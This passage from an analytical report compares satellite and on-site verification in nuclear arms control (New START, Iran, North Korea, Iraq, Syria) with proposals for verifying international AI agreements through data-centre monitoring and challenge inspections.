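The INF Treaty used satellites alongside inspectors, and it included cooperative measures that made mobile missiles easier to photograph. Under Article XII, each side could ask the other up to six times a year to display the long-range road-mobile missiles at one of its bases. The measure covered these missiles, which the treaty permitted, because banned SS-20s could otherwise have been hidden among them. Within six hours of a request, the host had to open the roofs of all the launcher shelters at the chosen base and move the missiles on their launchers into the open. It had to leave them there until 12 hours after the request.

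START I replaced this temporary arrangement with a broader one. Each party could make seven requests a year for the other to display weapons in the open. A request could cover the road-mobile launchers at one base (up to a tenth of the other side's deployed total), rail-mobile launchers, or the heavy bombers at one air base. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after it. The short notice made it hard to move extra missiles away, and the hours in the open gave satellites time to pass overhead.

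Such displays worked because a missile on its launcher is large enough for an analyst to count from above. The displays could not show how many warheads were under its nose cone, so inspectors still had to check that.

### Russia's warheads after the inspections stopped

New START, which took effect in 2011, required more precise information about warheads than START I. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted those actually on each missile instead of using a standard number for its type. Each heavy bomber still counted as one warhead. During the negotiations, the United States wanted to keep perimeter monitoring and unlimited exchanges of telemetry. According to PIR Center (2021), a Russian think tank, Russian negotiators saw no value in these because neither measure checked a specific limit in the new treaty.

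The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains how the count worked:

1. Twice a year each side declared its total number of deployed warheads and how many were at each missile or submarine base.
2. When inspectors arrived at a base, the host declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile there.
3. The inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads.
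4. They could do this up to ten times a year.

Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If Russia had given false warhead counts for one missile in ten, ten random choices would have had about a 65% chance of including at least one. If it had lied about one in a hundred, the chance would have been about 10%. The inspections were therefore better at discouraging widespread cheating than at finding a few extra warheads.

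On-site inspections under New START stopped in stages. Both countries suspended visits in 2020 because of COVID-19, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to inspectors, citing Western travel restrictions among other reasons, according to *FACTBOX* (2026) from TASS, the Russian state news agency. In February 2023 it suspended the rest of its participation, including data exchanges, but promised to respect the treaty's limits. In its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit.

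American intelligence could still rule out a large breach. The State Department concluded "with high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* describes a similar finding in the department's next report, published in January 2026.

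The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites the suspicion of a small excess as evidence of how capable national technical means can be, because the suspicion did not come from inspections. It is stronger evidence that they can rule out a large breach, since the State Department could not determine whether the small one had happened. The department acknowledges that inspections would also have left some uncertainty, though it says the visits and declarations would have been "uniquely valuable". The department did not judge that Russia's non-compliance threatened American national security.

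The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year without verification, but the United States rejected the offer. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two governments were not in talks on the subject. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that at their November summit in Shenzhen, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That agreement contains no commitment that satellites or inspectors could verify.

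Commercial satellite images still show a lot about Russia's forces. Kristensen and colleagues use them to follow work on silos, bases and warhead stores. They have concluded from images and other open sources that parts of Russia's modernisation are well behind schedule and that a nuclear weapons store in Belarus appears nearly complete.

The number of warheads on the missiles is much less certain. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads. This doesn't show that Russia exceeded the New START limit, because the estimate includes about 200 weapons at bomber bases that the treaty counted differently. They previously used Russia's declared totals to estimate how many warheads each type of missile carried. They expect confidence in such estimates to fall over time without new declarations.

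About 40 silos for the ageing SS-18 missile at Dombarovsky and Uzhur look intact, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether they still hold working missiles. With ten warheads each, those missiles could carry 400 warheads, about a quarter of the New START limit.

Russia could also increase its deployed warheads by up to 60% using the missiles and bombers it already has. Kristensen and colleagues think this would take hours or days for bombers and months for submarines, while changing the warheads on all the land-based missiles could take several years. Satellites might reveal unusual activity at storage sites and ports during a large increase, but not an exact count.

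Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose an agreement for a period when neither side will admit inspectors. States would monitor each other with government or commercial satellites, under what they call "cooperative technical means". According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, this could verify the number of missile launchers and track heavy bombers. The summary doesn't mention counting warheads. Without inspectors, negotiators would again limit much the same objects as in 1972, though with far better satellites and more help from the state being monitored.

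### Iran's missing uranium

Iran is a harder test of satellites because the main concern is a material that people can move and hide. Before June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily. It calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. The whole stock would fill about 130 litres, less than a bathtub, as solid uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process.

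Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the United States joined in, and Iran ended its cooperation with the IAEA. By November that year, inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). But a second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* says inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but have had no access to other facilities.

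Satellites have helped the IAEA to judge what is happening above ground. In October 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no sign of work to repair or rebuild the bombed sites. He added that satellite monitoring was no substitute for access, according to RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But an image taken on 1 February 2026 and published by The Jerusalem Post shows a new roof over a destroyed building at Isfahan. The roof was clear evidence of building work, but it also hid what was underneath from satellites.

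The most important unanswered question is where the enriched uranium is. PBS reported in October 2025 that the IAEA had seen movement around the sites where Iran stored it. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that images have also shown vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan. The vehicles could have been moving uranium, repairing the tunnels or doing something unrelated. In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA still could not verify where the stock was or what condition it was in. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium is also unaccounted for.

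The IAEA does not know exactly where one of Iran's declared sites is. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing prevented them from going. Weiss says diplomats suspect that the plant is in the tunnels, but nobody has confirmed this. Satellites are little help in checking a declaration when the site is underground and its location is vague.

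The IAEA also cannot tell from outside whether Iran is enriching uranium. Euronews (2026) quotes a February report in which the agency said it could not verify whether Iran had suspended all such work. Inspectors had much better evidence before the war, when they took dust samples that could reveal how far Iran had enriched its uranium, and in April 2021 they confirmed that it had begun enriching to 60%. Sampling the air over a wide area would be a poor replacement. Göttsche and Glaser cite an IAEA study that found centrifuge enrichment plants to be the hardest nuclear facilities to detect this way.

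Inspectors may be unable to find out later what happened while they were away. Georgia Tech, in an explainer on the IAEA's methods, describes seals, cameras and repeated visits as a chain of evidence over time. If Iran allowed inspectors back, they could weigh the uranium they found, but they might not be able to establish what had happened to the rest. In an AI agreement, a similar gap in inspections could leave inspectors unsure whether the owner had moved chips or trained a model in the meantime.

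Uranium is nevertheless much easier to hide than a large cluster of chips, because it needs no power in storage. A state could also keep chips in a warehouse, but training a model there would require the power and cooling that reveal large sites.

### Is a data centre like a missile silo?

A large data centre shares some of the properties that made silos suitable for satellite monitoring, but differs in its contents and purpose.

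| Property | Missile silo | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Fixed | The building is fixed, but the owner can move the chips |
| Construction | Months of digging in the open | Months of work in the open for a large site, but little to see if the owner converts an existing building |
| Smallest size | Large enough for a long-range missile | A few racks in an office |
| Appearance | Distinctive | Similar to other data centres or, if small, to ordinary buildings |
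| Contents | A missile with an unknown number of warheads | Chips of unknown type and number |
| Purpose | To launch a missile | Permitted or forbidden computing, mostly for civilian customers |
| Signs of a change in use | Crews have to open the silo to change the missile or its warheads | None outside when chips switch from inference to training |

A freeze on large new data centres would be the closest match to SALT I. Verifiers could check it by looking for construction, as American analysts looked for new silos. Without an agreed definition of a data centre, they could measure a site and still be unable to show a violation, as happened to the Americans with the SS-19.

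A ban on deliberate concealment would also be useful, but an exception for existing building practices would weaken it. A state could defend indoor substations or a lack of outdoor cooling equipment as normal practice, since some builders already use these designs.

A limit on the number of data centre buildings would also have the weakness that undermined SALT I, which capped missile silos but not the warheads in them. An SS-18 silo could hold ten times as many warheads as a silo with a single-warhead missile. Similarly, Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha building due in 2028 to have roughly ten times the compute of the first one there. A limit on buildings would therefore restrict compute less as chips improved, even if nobody cheated.

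An AI agreement could borrow START I's solution and count every megawatt as a standard amount of compute. Using Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 of 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a verifier could calculate a total without knowing which chips each site contained. But the rule would overstate the compute of countries with less efficient chips. Huawei's 170 MW Horinger site would count as about 200,000 H100-equivalents, nearly two and a half times what Epoch AI estimates it has. China would probably object, or ask for a lower ratio and let inspectors confirm the type of chip. The parties would also have to raise the ratio as chips improved.

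Counting AI chips does not show what they are used for, and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons are a better comparison for this problem than missile silos. Almost all of the missiles, aircraft and other systems that could deliver these weapons can carry either nuclear or conventional ones, so counting the systems does not give the number of nuclear warheads. The American government's long-standing estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 such warheads has a much wider range than its estimates of long-range forces.

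An enrichment plant resembles a data centre even more closely. Its many similar machines can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and it is hard to tell which from outside. This comparison makes the IAEA's experience in Iran a warning, although a large data centre's power and cooling make it easier to find than a centrifuge plant.

A small breach may also matter more under an AI agreement than under an arms treaty. If Russia had a few more warheads than New START's limit of 1,550, the military balance would hardly change, so the United States could tolerate some uncertainty. Under a training threshold, a single forbidden run could produce the model that the agreement was meant to prevent. The developer could then copy the model to other sites, so closing the data centre would not undo the breach.

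## What happened when satellite evidence was used to demand an inspection?

Vehicles photographed near the tunnels at Isfahan in Iran have raised suspicions that only an on-site inspection could settle. In four earlier disputes, satellite images helped persuade governments or the IAEA to seek one.

| Dispute | What the images showed | Who wanted entry | Response | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
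| Yongbyon, North Korea, 1992–93 | A hidden lower storey, and a waste site disappearing under earth | IAEA | Refusal | Nothing, as they never got in |
| Kumchang-ri, North Korea, 1998–99 | Digging in a mountainside | United States | Entry, alongside food aid | Empty tunnels |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | New buildings, and vehicles beside bunkers | UN Security Council | Entry, under threat of war | No revived weapons programmes |
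| Dair Alzour, Syria, 2007–26 | A building of the right size and shape for a reactor | IAEA | Entry to the bombed site in 2008, but not to three others | Uranium particles in 2008; a reactor's cooling system and 73 tonnes of uranium in 2026 |

### North Korea's waste sites

At Yongbyon, satellite images added to a doubt that inspectors had already raised. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In May 1992 it gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material and facilities, which included a nearly complete plant for reprocessing (separating plutonium from used reactor fuel). North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel there only once, in 1990, and obtained a small quantity of plutonium.

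Inspectors sampled North Korea's plutonium and waste, and the two did not match. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, compared them to two gloves from different pairs in a briefing to the UN Security Council, published by IAEA (1993). The mismatch implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste the inspectors had not seen. The analyses also suggested several rounds of reprocessing, but they could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or to the kilograms needed for a bomb.

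The missing waste could help answer that question, and it would be hard to hide. Blix said that reprocessing leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste for every kilogram of plutonium, whereas several kilograms of the metal take up no more space than a fist. The United States gave the IAEA satellite pictures of two places at Yongbyon where the waste might be:

- **A building beside the reprocessing plant.** IAEA officials had visited it in September 1992. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw only military equipment. But pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, later hidden by landscaping, that looked designed for nuclear waste.
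- **An outdoor site laid out like a waste store.** It resembled one that the IAEA knew near Baghdad. Pictures from the autumn of 1992 showed that North Korea was covering it with earth, had removed the road and had planted trees and shrubs.

The officials had been inside the building without realising it had a basement. A brief, escorted visit can therefore reveal less than an archive of satellite pictures. But the pictures could not show what was in the basement, so the IAEA wanted to go back and take samples.

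The IAEA first asked for an informal visit, which it hoped North Korea would find easier to accept. When that failed, it formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, the first time it had demanded one at an undeclared site. North Korea replied that both sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. It also objected to the IAEA's use of information from a third party, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

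The IAEA answered that its own samples had cast doubt on North Korea's list, so it could not ignore the pictures. This argument was strong because, although North Korea could call American pictures hostile propaganda, the samples came from material it had presented to inspectors itself. The IAEA also offered to discuss how to protect military secrets during the visit, as long as inspectors could still take samples.

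In a closed meeting later that month, Blix's staff showed the pictures to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents the agency's member states. A speaker in an oral history from PNNL, an American national laboratory, recalls that the Board had never before had such a presentation about one country. The speaker thought the pictures of the disappearing waste site were enough to win the Board's support. The Board called for access on 25 February, without needing a vote.

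North Korea still refused. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found the country in breach of its inspection agreement and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, as the anti-nuclear group WISE International reported at the time. It did not open the two sites. It instead signed the Agreed Framework with the United States in 1994, under which it froze its known plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

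North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Analysts still watch one of the sites by satellite, as 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) shows. Satellite images convinced the Board that inspectors should go in, but after three decades they have not revealed how much plutonium North Korea made before 1992.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

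In August 1998 American newspapers reported that spy satellites had photographed thousands of North Koreans digging into a mountainside at Kumchang-ri, near Yongbyon. Some American officials feared that the tunnels were for a secret reactor or reprocessing plant, which would have undermined the Agreed Framework.

Quinones argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence policy. He had worked on North Korea at the State Department and had seen on visits to the country that it used underground sites for many purposes. He urged the United States to insist on an inspection before drawing conclusions. This time there were no mismatched samples to suggest that the site was nuclear.

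North Korea said the tunnels were for storing food, and asked for $300 million to let Americans see them. It dropped the demand in March 1999 after months of talks. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States agreed to help North Korea grow potatoes and continued to send large amounts of food, which it called purely humanitarian. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, reports that North Korea received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, after the inspection. The match with the original demand suggests that the food was at least partly a payment, but North Korea was also in a famine and might have received much of it anyway.

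Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site in May 1999 and found a large, empty tunnel complex. The U.S. Department of State saw no basis for concluding that North Korea had broken the agreement, but noted that construction had not reached the stage when builders would install nuclear equipment. In its full report in June, the department said that almost all the tunnels were still bare rock, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) announced that a second team had found the complex unchanged a year later.

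The satellite images had correctly shown digging, but the site contained no nuclear plant. North Korea could have removed equipment in the nine months between the press reports and the visit. The bare rock makes it unlikely that a finished plant had been there, but it reveals little about what North Korea meant to build. NTI notes that critics of the inspections thought North Korea could still convert the site later.

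The visit also gave the United States no right to inspect other sites. The State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), describes the visit as exceptional and made at North Korea's invitation. If every suspicious tunnel required a new bargain, the host could demand concessions even for false alarms, and would have a reason to create them.

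### Iraq's bunkers and new buildings

Inspectors had no trouble getting into suspicious sites in Iraq. In November 2002 the Security Council demanded immediate and unrestricted access for them, and the United States was preparing to invade. Iraq let them in later that month, so they could quickly check what analysts had inferred from satellite images.

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, showed the Security Council pictures of ammunition bunkers at Taji, near Baghdad. Powell said four of them held chemical weapons, citing a security post and a decontamination vehicle. Both were missing from a later picture, which Powell took as evidence that Iraq had cleaned up the site before inspectors arrived. Blix, who by then led the UN's inspectors for chemical and biological weapons, replied on 14 February that the pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movements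 they showed could just as easily have been routine.

Powell treated the vehicle's presence as evidence of chemical weapons and its later absence as evidence of concealment, so on that reading Iraq could not have cleared itself. An inspection can settle such a dispute only if the accuser accepts beforehand that some findings would count against the accusation.

The IAEA had used satellite images to identify buildings that Iraq had put up or rebuilt since inspections stopped in 1998. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, its director general, told the council that inspectors had found no sign of renewed nuclear work in those buildings. By then the agency had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. The invasion began less than two weeks later. A later American-led search of the country found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

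An American presidential commission examined the mistake in 2005. It found that analysts had relied heavily on sightings of one type of tanker lorry, which they associated with chemical weapons but which also had innocent uses. Activity at suspicious sites had seemed to increase in 2002, but this may have been partly because satellites were photographing them more often. An inspectorate could make the same error with any kind of building if it compared a year with many images to a year with few.

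Iraq is the clearest case of inspectors correcting a false reading of satellite images. But their findings did not prevent the war, so other governments had reason to doubt that admitting inspectors would protect them.

### Syria's reactor

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007, before anyone had asked for an inspection. Only in April 2008 did the IAEA hear an allegation that the building was an unfinished nuclear reactor that North Korea had helped to build. Governments with evidence about the site had withheld it from the agency for at least seven months.

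On 2 May 2008 the IAEA asked to visit Dair Alzour and three other places allegedly connected with it. Syria said the building at Dair Alzour had been military and had no nuclear purpose. It let inspectors into the bombed site on 23 June but kept them out of the other three, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008).

The bombed building in Syria was gone by the time inspectors arrived. The first post-bombing commercial image that the IAEA could obtain, taken on 24 October 2007, showed that Syria had cleared and levelled much of the site. For the seven weeks between the bombing and that image, the agency had to rely mainly on pictures from member states, and it sought their permission to show these to Syria. When it later offered to share its images, Syria declined, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards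 Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2009).

The IAEA's fullest analysis is *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Commercial images from 2001 to 2007 showed a building with dimensions comparable to those of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Pictures from two governments, taken just after bombing had exposed the building's interior, showed what looked like a central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and a pond for used fuel. The agency also bought a radar image from the same period, which was consistent with the governments' pictures as far as its resolution allowed.

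Ground samples from the 2008 visit contained particles of chemically processed uranium, which no satellite could have detected. Syria said the particles came from Israel's missiles, but the IAEA considered this improbable because of the particles' form and distribution.

Inspectors also saw powerful pumps drawing water from the river. The pumps could have cooled a reactor of about 25 MW, but Syria said they supplied a water treatment plant 5 km away. The IAEA compared the pipes with earlier images and found that Syria had connected the pumps to the treatment plant only after the bombing, which it could not have learned from the visit or the images alone.

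The IAEA concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It said absolute proof was impossible in such cases and it had to draw reasonable inferences from all the evidence. But it could not assess the other three places. Images showed that Syria had landscaped them and removed large containers soon after the agency first asked to visit. The IAEA acknowledged that this work might have been unrelated to Dair Alzour.

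In June 2011 the Board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. Inspectors did not take samples at the three places until 2024, in the last year of Bashar al-Assad's rule. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that they found uranium particles at one of the three, some consistent with an early step in making reactor fuel.

Syria's next government gave the IAEA unrestricted access in 2025, and in July 2026 it told the agency about another site where it had discovered nuclear material. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) cites press reports that American officials thought the material was uranium oxide. Inspectors found that it was uranium metal. Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, said they had to knock down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it (Liechtenstein, 2026,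 *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

The IAEA confirmed that Syria had been building a nuclear reactor at Dair Alzour, which Grossi described as almost complete when Israel attacked. The Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that excavators uncovered cooling equipment there consistent with a reactor. There were about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods, according to Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026). The IAEA's board closed the case in September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe*.

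The agency's 2011 judgement, based on images and a single visit to a levelled site, was therefore correct. But inspectors learned where the fuel was only because a new government told them, almost 19 years after the bombing. Had the reactor still been standing in 2008, such a delay would have given Syria ample time to produce plutonium.

### Who can demand entry, and who can stop it?

Treaties differ in what evidence an inspection request needs and in what happens when states disagree about it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions, is not in force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. The IAEA's powers come from its agreements with each country.

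| | Test-ban treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA special inspection | IAEA complementary access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Any party | Any party | The agency | The agency |
| Trigger | Data from the treaty's monitoring network, national technical means or both | A concern about compliance, with the information behind it | The agency finds the state's information inadequate | A need to check for undeclared nuclear material or resolve an inconsistency |
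| Role of the council or board | At least 30 of 51 members must vote for the inspection | 31 of 41 members can vote to stop it | The Board can call for access if the state refuses | None before the visit |
| Timing | A decision within 96 hours, and arrival within six days of the request | At least 12 hours' notice before arrival | No fixed deadline | Usually 24 hours' notice |
| Use so far | None | None | Refused by North Korea in 1993 | Routine |

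The test-ban treaty explicitly allows countries to use satellite evidence to request an inspection, but negotiators argued for a long time before agreeing to this. Some objected that countries with better satellites would use them selectively against others. The United States insisted on the right to use its own instruments, according to an American commentary on the treaty in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*. As a compromise, a request may rest on national technical means (a country's own monitoring systems, including satellites), on the treaty's worldwide sensor network, or on both. The network monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive material, and every party can see its data. A defector's testimony alone would not be enough to support a request.

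The text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) sets out a tight schedule:

1. The accusing state sends its request to the treaty organisation's director-general and Executive Council.
2. The director-general informs the accused state within six hours and asks for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours.
3. The council votes within 96 hours of receiving the request. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.
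4. If at least 30 members vote in favour, inspectors arrive within six days of the original request.
5. They send a progress report within 25 days of the council's approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all members, which means 26, votes to stop it.

The deadlines are short because some traces of a nuclear explosion soon fade. At Dair Alzour, by comparison, the inspectors arrived more than nine months after the bombing.

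The Chemical Weapons Convention requires opponents of an inspection to win the vote. Under Article IX, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members vote against it within 12 hours. They may block a request only if they consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The article does not limit the evidence to technical data, so a request could cite satellite images, informants or trade records.

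The difference matters most when many countries abstain. If 25 members of the test-ban council voted for an inspection, ten voted against and 16 abstained, the request would fail. Under the chemical weapons rule, abstentions help the country requesting the inspection. An inspection would go ahead even if 30 of the 41 members voted to stop it.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. The voting rule cannot be the main obstacle, since an accuser needs so little support. Countries may not want to reveal their intelligence or provoke a request in return. An accuser would also risk embarrassment if inspectors found nothing, as at Kumchang-ri. The convention adds to that risk by requiring the council to consider afterwards whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and perhaps whether it should help pay for it.

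The IAEA itself decides that it needs a special inspection, so no government has to make the accusation. But under its agreement with North Korea, the IAEA had to consult the state first and then arrange access "in agreement with" it. If the IAEA's Board considered the matter essential and urgent, it could call on the state to act without delay. If the state still refused, the Board could report it to the Security Council. North Korea's case went through all these stages in less than two months.

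In 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme and the dispute with North Korea, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives it more information and wider access. Inspectors can use complementary access to check for undeclared material, usually with a day's notice, or two hours' notice for another building at a nuclear site they are already visiting. More than 130 countries have accepted the protocol. Because these visits are routine, requesting one need not be an accusation. But neither North Korea nor Assad's Syria brought the protocol into force, so the agency could not use complementary access in the two countries where it most needed it.

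### Why some states let inspectors in

Whether inspectors got in did not depend on the quality of the evidence. North Korea refused an inspection at Yongbyon, where the evidence was strongest and samples and images agreed. Inspectors entered Kumchang-ri and Iraq, where the evidence was much weaker. One reason may be that a state with no violation to hide has less to lose from a visit. A refusal can therefore be evidence of a violation, but only weak evidence, because innocent states also have military and commercial secrets to protect.

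The evidence did affect whether other countries supported the request. In 1993 the samples let the Board justify demanding access without having to trust American satellites. The IAEA had no earlier samples from Dair Alzour because Syria had never declared the site. In 2011 only 17 of the Board's 35 members voted to find Syria in breach, while six voted against and 11 abstained. An inspection request with the same share of support would fail under the test-ban treaty's rule but succeed under the Chemical Weapons Convention's.

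A voting rule can authorise an inspection but can't force the host to allow it. Once a request had support, the outcome depended largely on the consequences of refusing. Iraq faced an invasion. North Korea could expect food if it opened Kumchang-ri, whereas its refusal at Yongbyon was followed by an agreement that promised it fuel and reactors. Syria kept three sites closed for 16 years without any penalty from the Security Council.

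Trust in the images is easier to improve. In 1993 the IAEA's use of another country's satellite pictures was novel and contentious. According to Wagman and Nicula-Golovei's *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, the agency now routinely buys commercial images to check what states declare, plan visits and look for undeclared activities. A host can no longer dismiss all such pictures as the work of a hostile government, since anyone can buy an image of the same place from another vendor. But independent images would not have prevented the mistake at Taji, where both sides agreed that the vehicle was there but disagreed about its purpose.

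## How could a satellite finding lead to an inspection of a data centre?

North Korea and Syria kept inspectors out of suspicious sites for years. Such delays would be unacceptable under an AI agreement, so negotiators would have to decide in advance what a government could do with a suspicious satellite image. Several proposals combine satellites with inspections of suspected sites, but some specify the steps between the two in more detail than others.

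### What the proposals contain

In an early statement of the idea in 2024, Wasil and colleagues suggested using satellites to look for undeclared data centres. They also suggested challenge inspections, "called for on short notice based on suspicions of noncompliance", but did not specify how strong the suspicion must be. They left it to later researchers to work out who should decide, how to divide power between countries and what to do about a violation.

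In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues separate two problems: accounting for all the computing at known data centres, and making sure that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Satellite images help mainly with the second. Baker and colleagues also suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of a verification tool to punish a state. This requirement would limit abuse of enforcement powers, but it would not determine who may order an inspection.

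Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellites and intelligence work make it harder for states to "get away with incomplete or inaccurate declarations", such as a list that omits a site. They do not expect these methods to reliably reveal what a rival's chips are computing. They treat which institution should oversee verification and how certain each state needs to be as political questions for the states involved.

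*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 methods that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. The agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and other information, such as news and scientific papers. Krawec recommends a similar comparison for AI, but takes no position on whether the world needs an international AI agency, which would be the obvious body to order an inspection.

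The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much more specific, because it is written as legal text.

| Subject | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Satellites | Parties may not interfere with each other's satellites or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" |
| Questions | A party must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days |
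| Trigger | "Credible information about dangerous AI activities" |
| Decision | "Approval by consensus of the Executive Council" |
| Access | Within 24 hours of the council's call for an inspection |
| Inspectors | Both the accuser and the accused must approve them |
| Quota | At most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory |

The ban on concealment is stricter than the one in SALT I because it has no exception for existing building practices. A state could not defend a new roof over its cooling equipment just by showing that it had always built that way. However, the draft does not define "credible", so the parties could argue about whether a satellite image was enough.

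The voting rule is a more serious weakness. The Executive Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree. As written, the rule would apparently let each country block any inspection on its own territory, even though their compliance matters most. Any member added later would also have a veto. No single state has a veto under the test-ban treaty or the Chemical Weapons Convention.

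Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act quickly and that no agreement will work without both powers. Those are good reasons to give each power a large role, but they don't require giving it a veto over inspections on its own territory. If the accused power could not vote, the accuser would decide alone on a council of two, and the quota of 20 would be the main protection against harassment.

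### From an image to a visit

Negotiators could build a fuller procedure from these proposals and from arms control practice. Suppose that an analyst notices a large building with enough outdoor cooling for 20 MW of computers. The case might go through seven steps:

1. The analyst checks whether the building is a known site. A database could help here, and Krawec recommends copying the IAEA's Open Source Information System. Twice a day, that system gathers new material such as news, company announcements and social media posts. It tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard it.
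2. The analyst orders an image from another kind of sensor, such as a thermal or radar satellite.
3. The inspectorate compares the building with the host's declarations and, if it can get them, with electricity records.
4. It asks the host to explain. The building may be a cold store or a factory, and the host could offer photographs, electricity bills or a video tour.
5. If the answer is unconvincing, the council or agency decides whether to send inspectors.
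6. Inspectors visit under managed access.
7. The council decides whether there has been a breach, and what to do about it.

The third step depends on how much the parties declare. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party would list the location, type, number and connections of its AI chips within 120 days, and update the list at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A legitimate new data centre might therefore be missing from the latest list, but its chips should appear in the notices.

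Krawec describes a confidential inventory that would include cooling systems as well as chips. This would be especially useful to satellite analysts, who could compare the declared cooling equipment with what they saw outside. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no central authority exists to require companies to submit such inventories.

Some legitimate sites might be missing from any list that analysts could consult. Harack and colleagues suggest researching data centres in movable containers, which armed forces could keep at undisclosed locations while still allowing some form of monitoring. If an agreement permitted these, an analyst who found one might mistake it for a violation. The host would then have to reveal a military site or remain under suspicion.

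Asking the host for an explanation takes little effort and could clear many buildings of suspicion, but it also warns a guilty host. An inspectorate with strong evidence and little time might therefore skip this step. The draft treaty appears to allow that, since a party can request a challenge inspection without first raising a concern.

Under managed access, inspectors could start by checking only whether the building contains a large number of AI chips. They could follow the power cables and cooling pipes to the rooms they serve, while the host covered screens and unrelated equipment. If the building turned out to be a factory, they might not need to see anything more. If they found racks of AI chips, they would need to record how many there were, what type they were and how they were connected, and the rules for declared sites could then apply. Harack and colleagues advise governments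 to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, which would make such visits easier to accept.

### How many alarms would be false?

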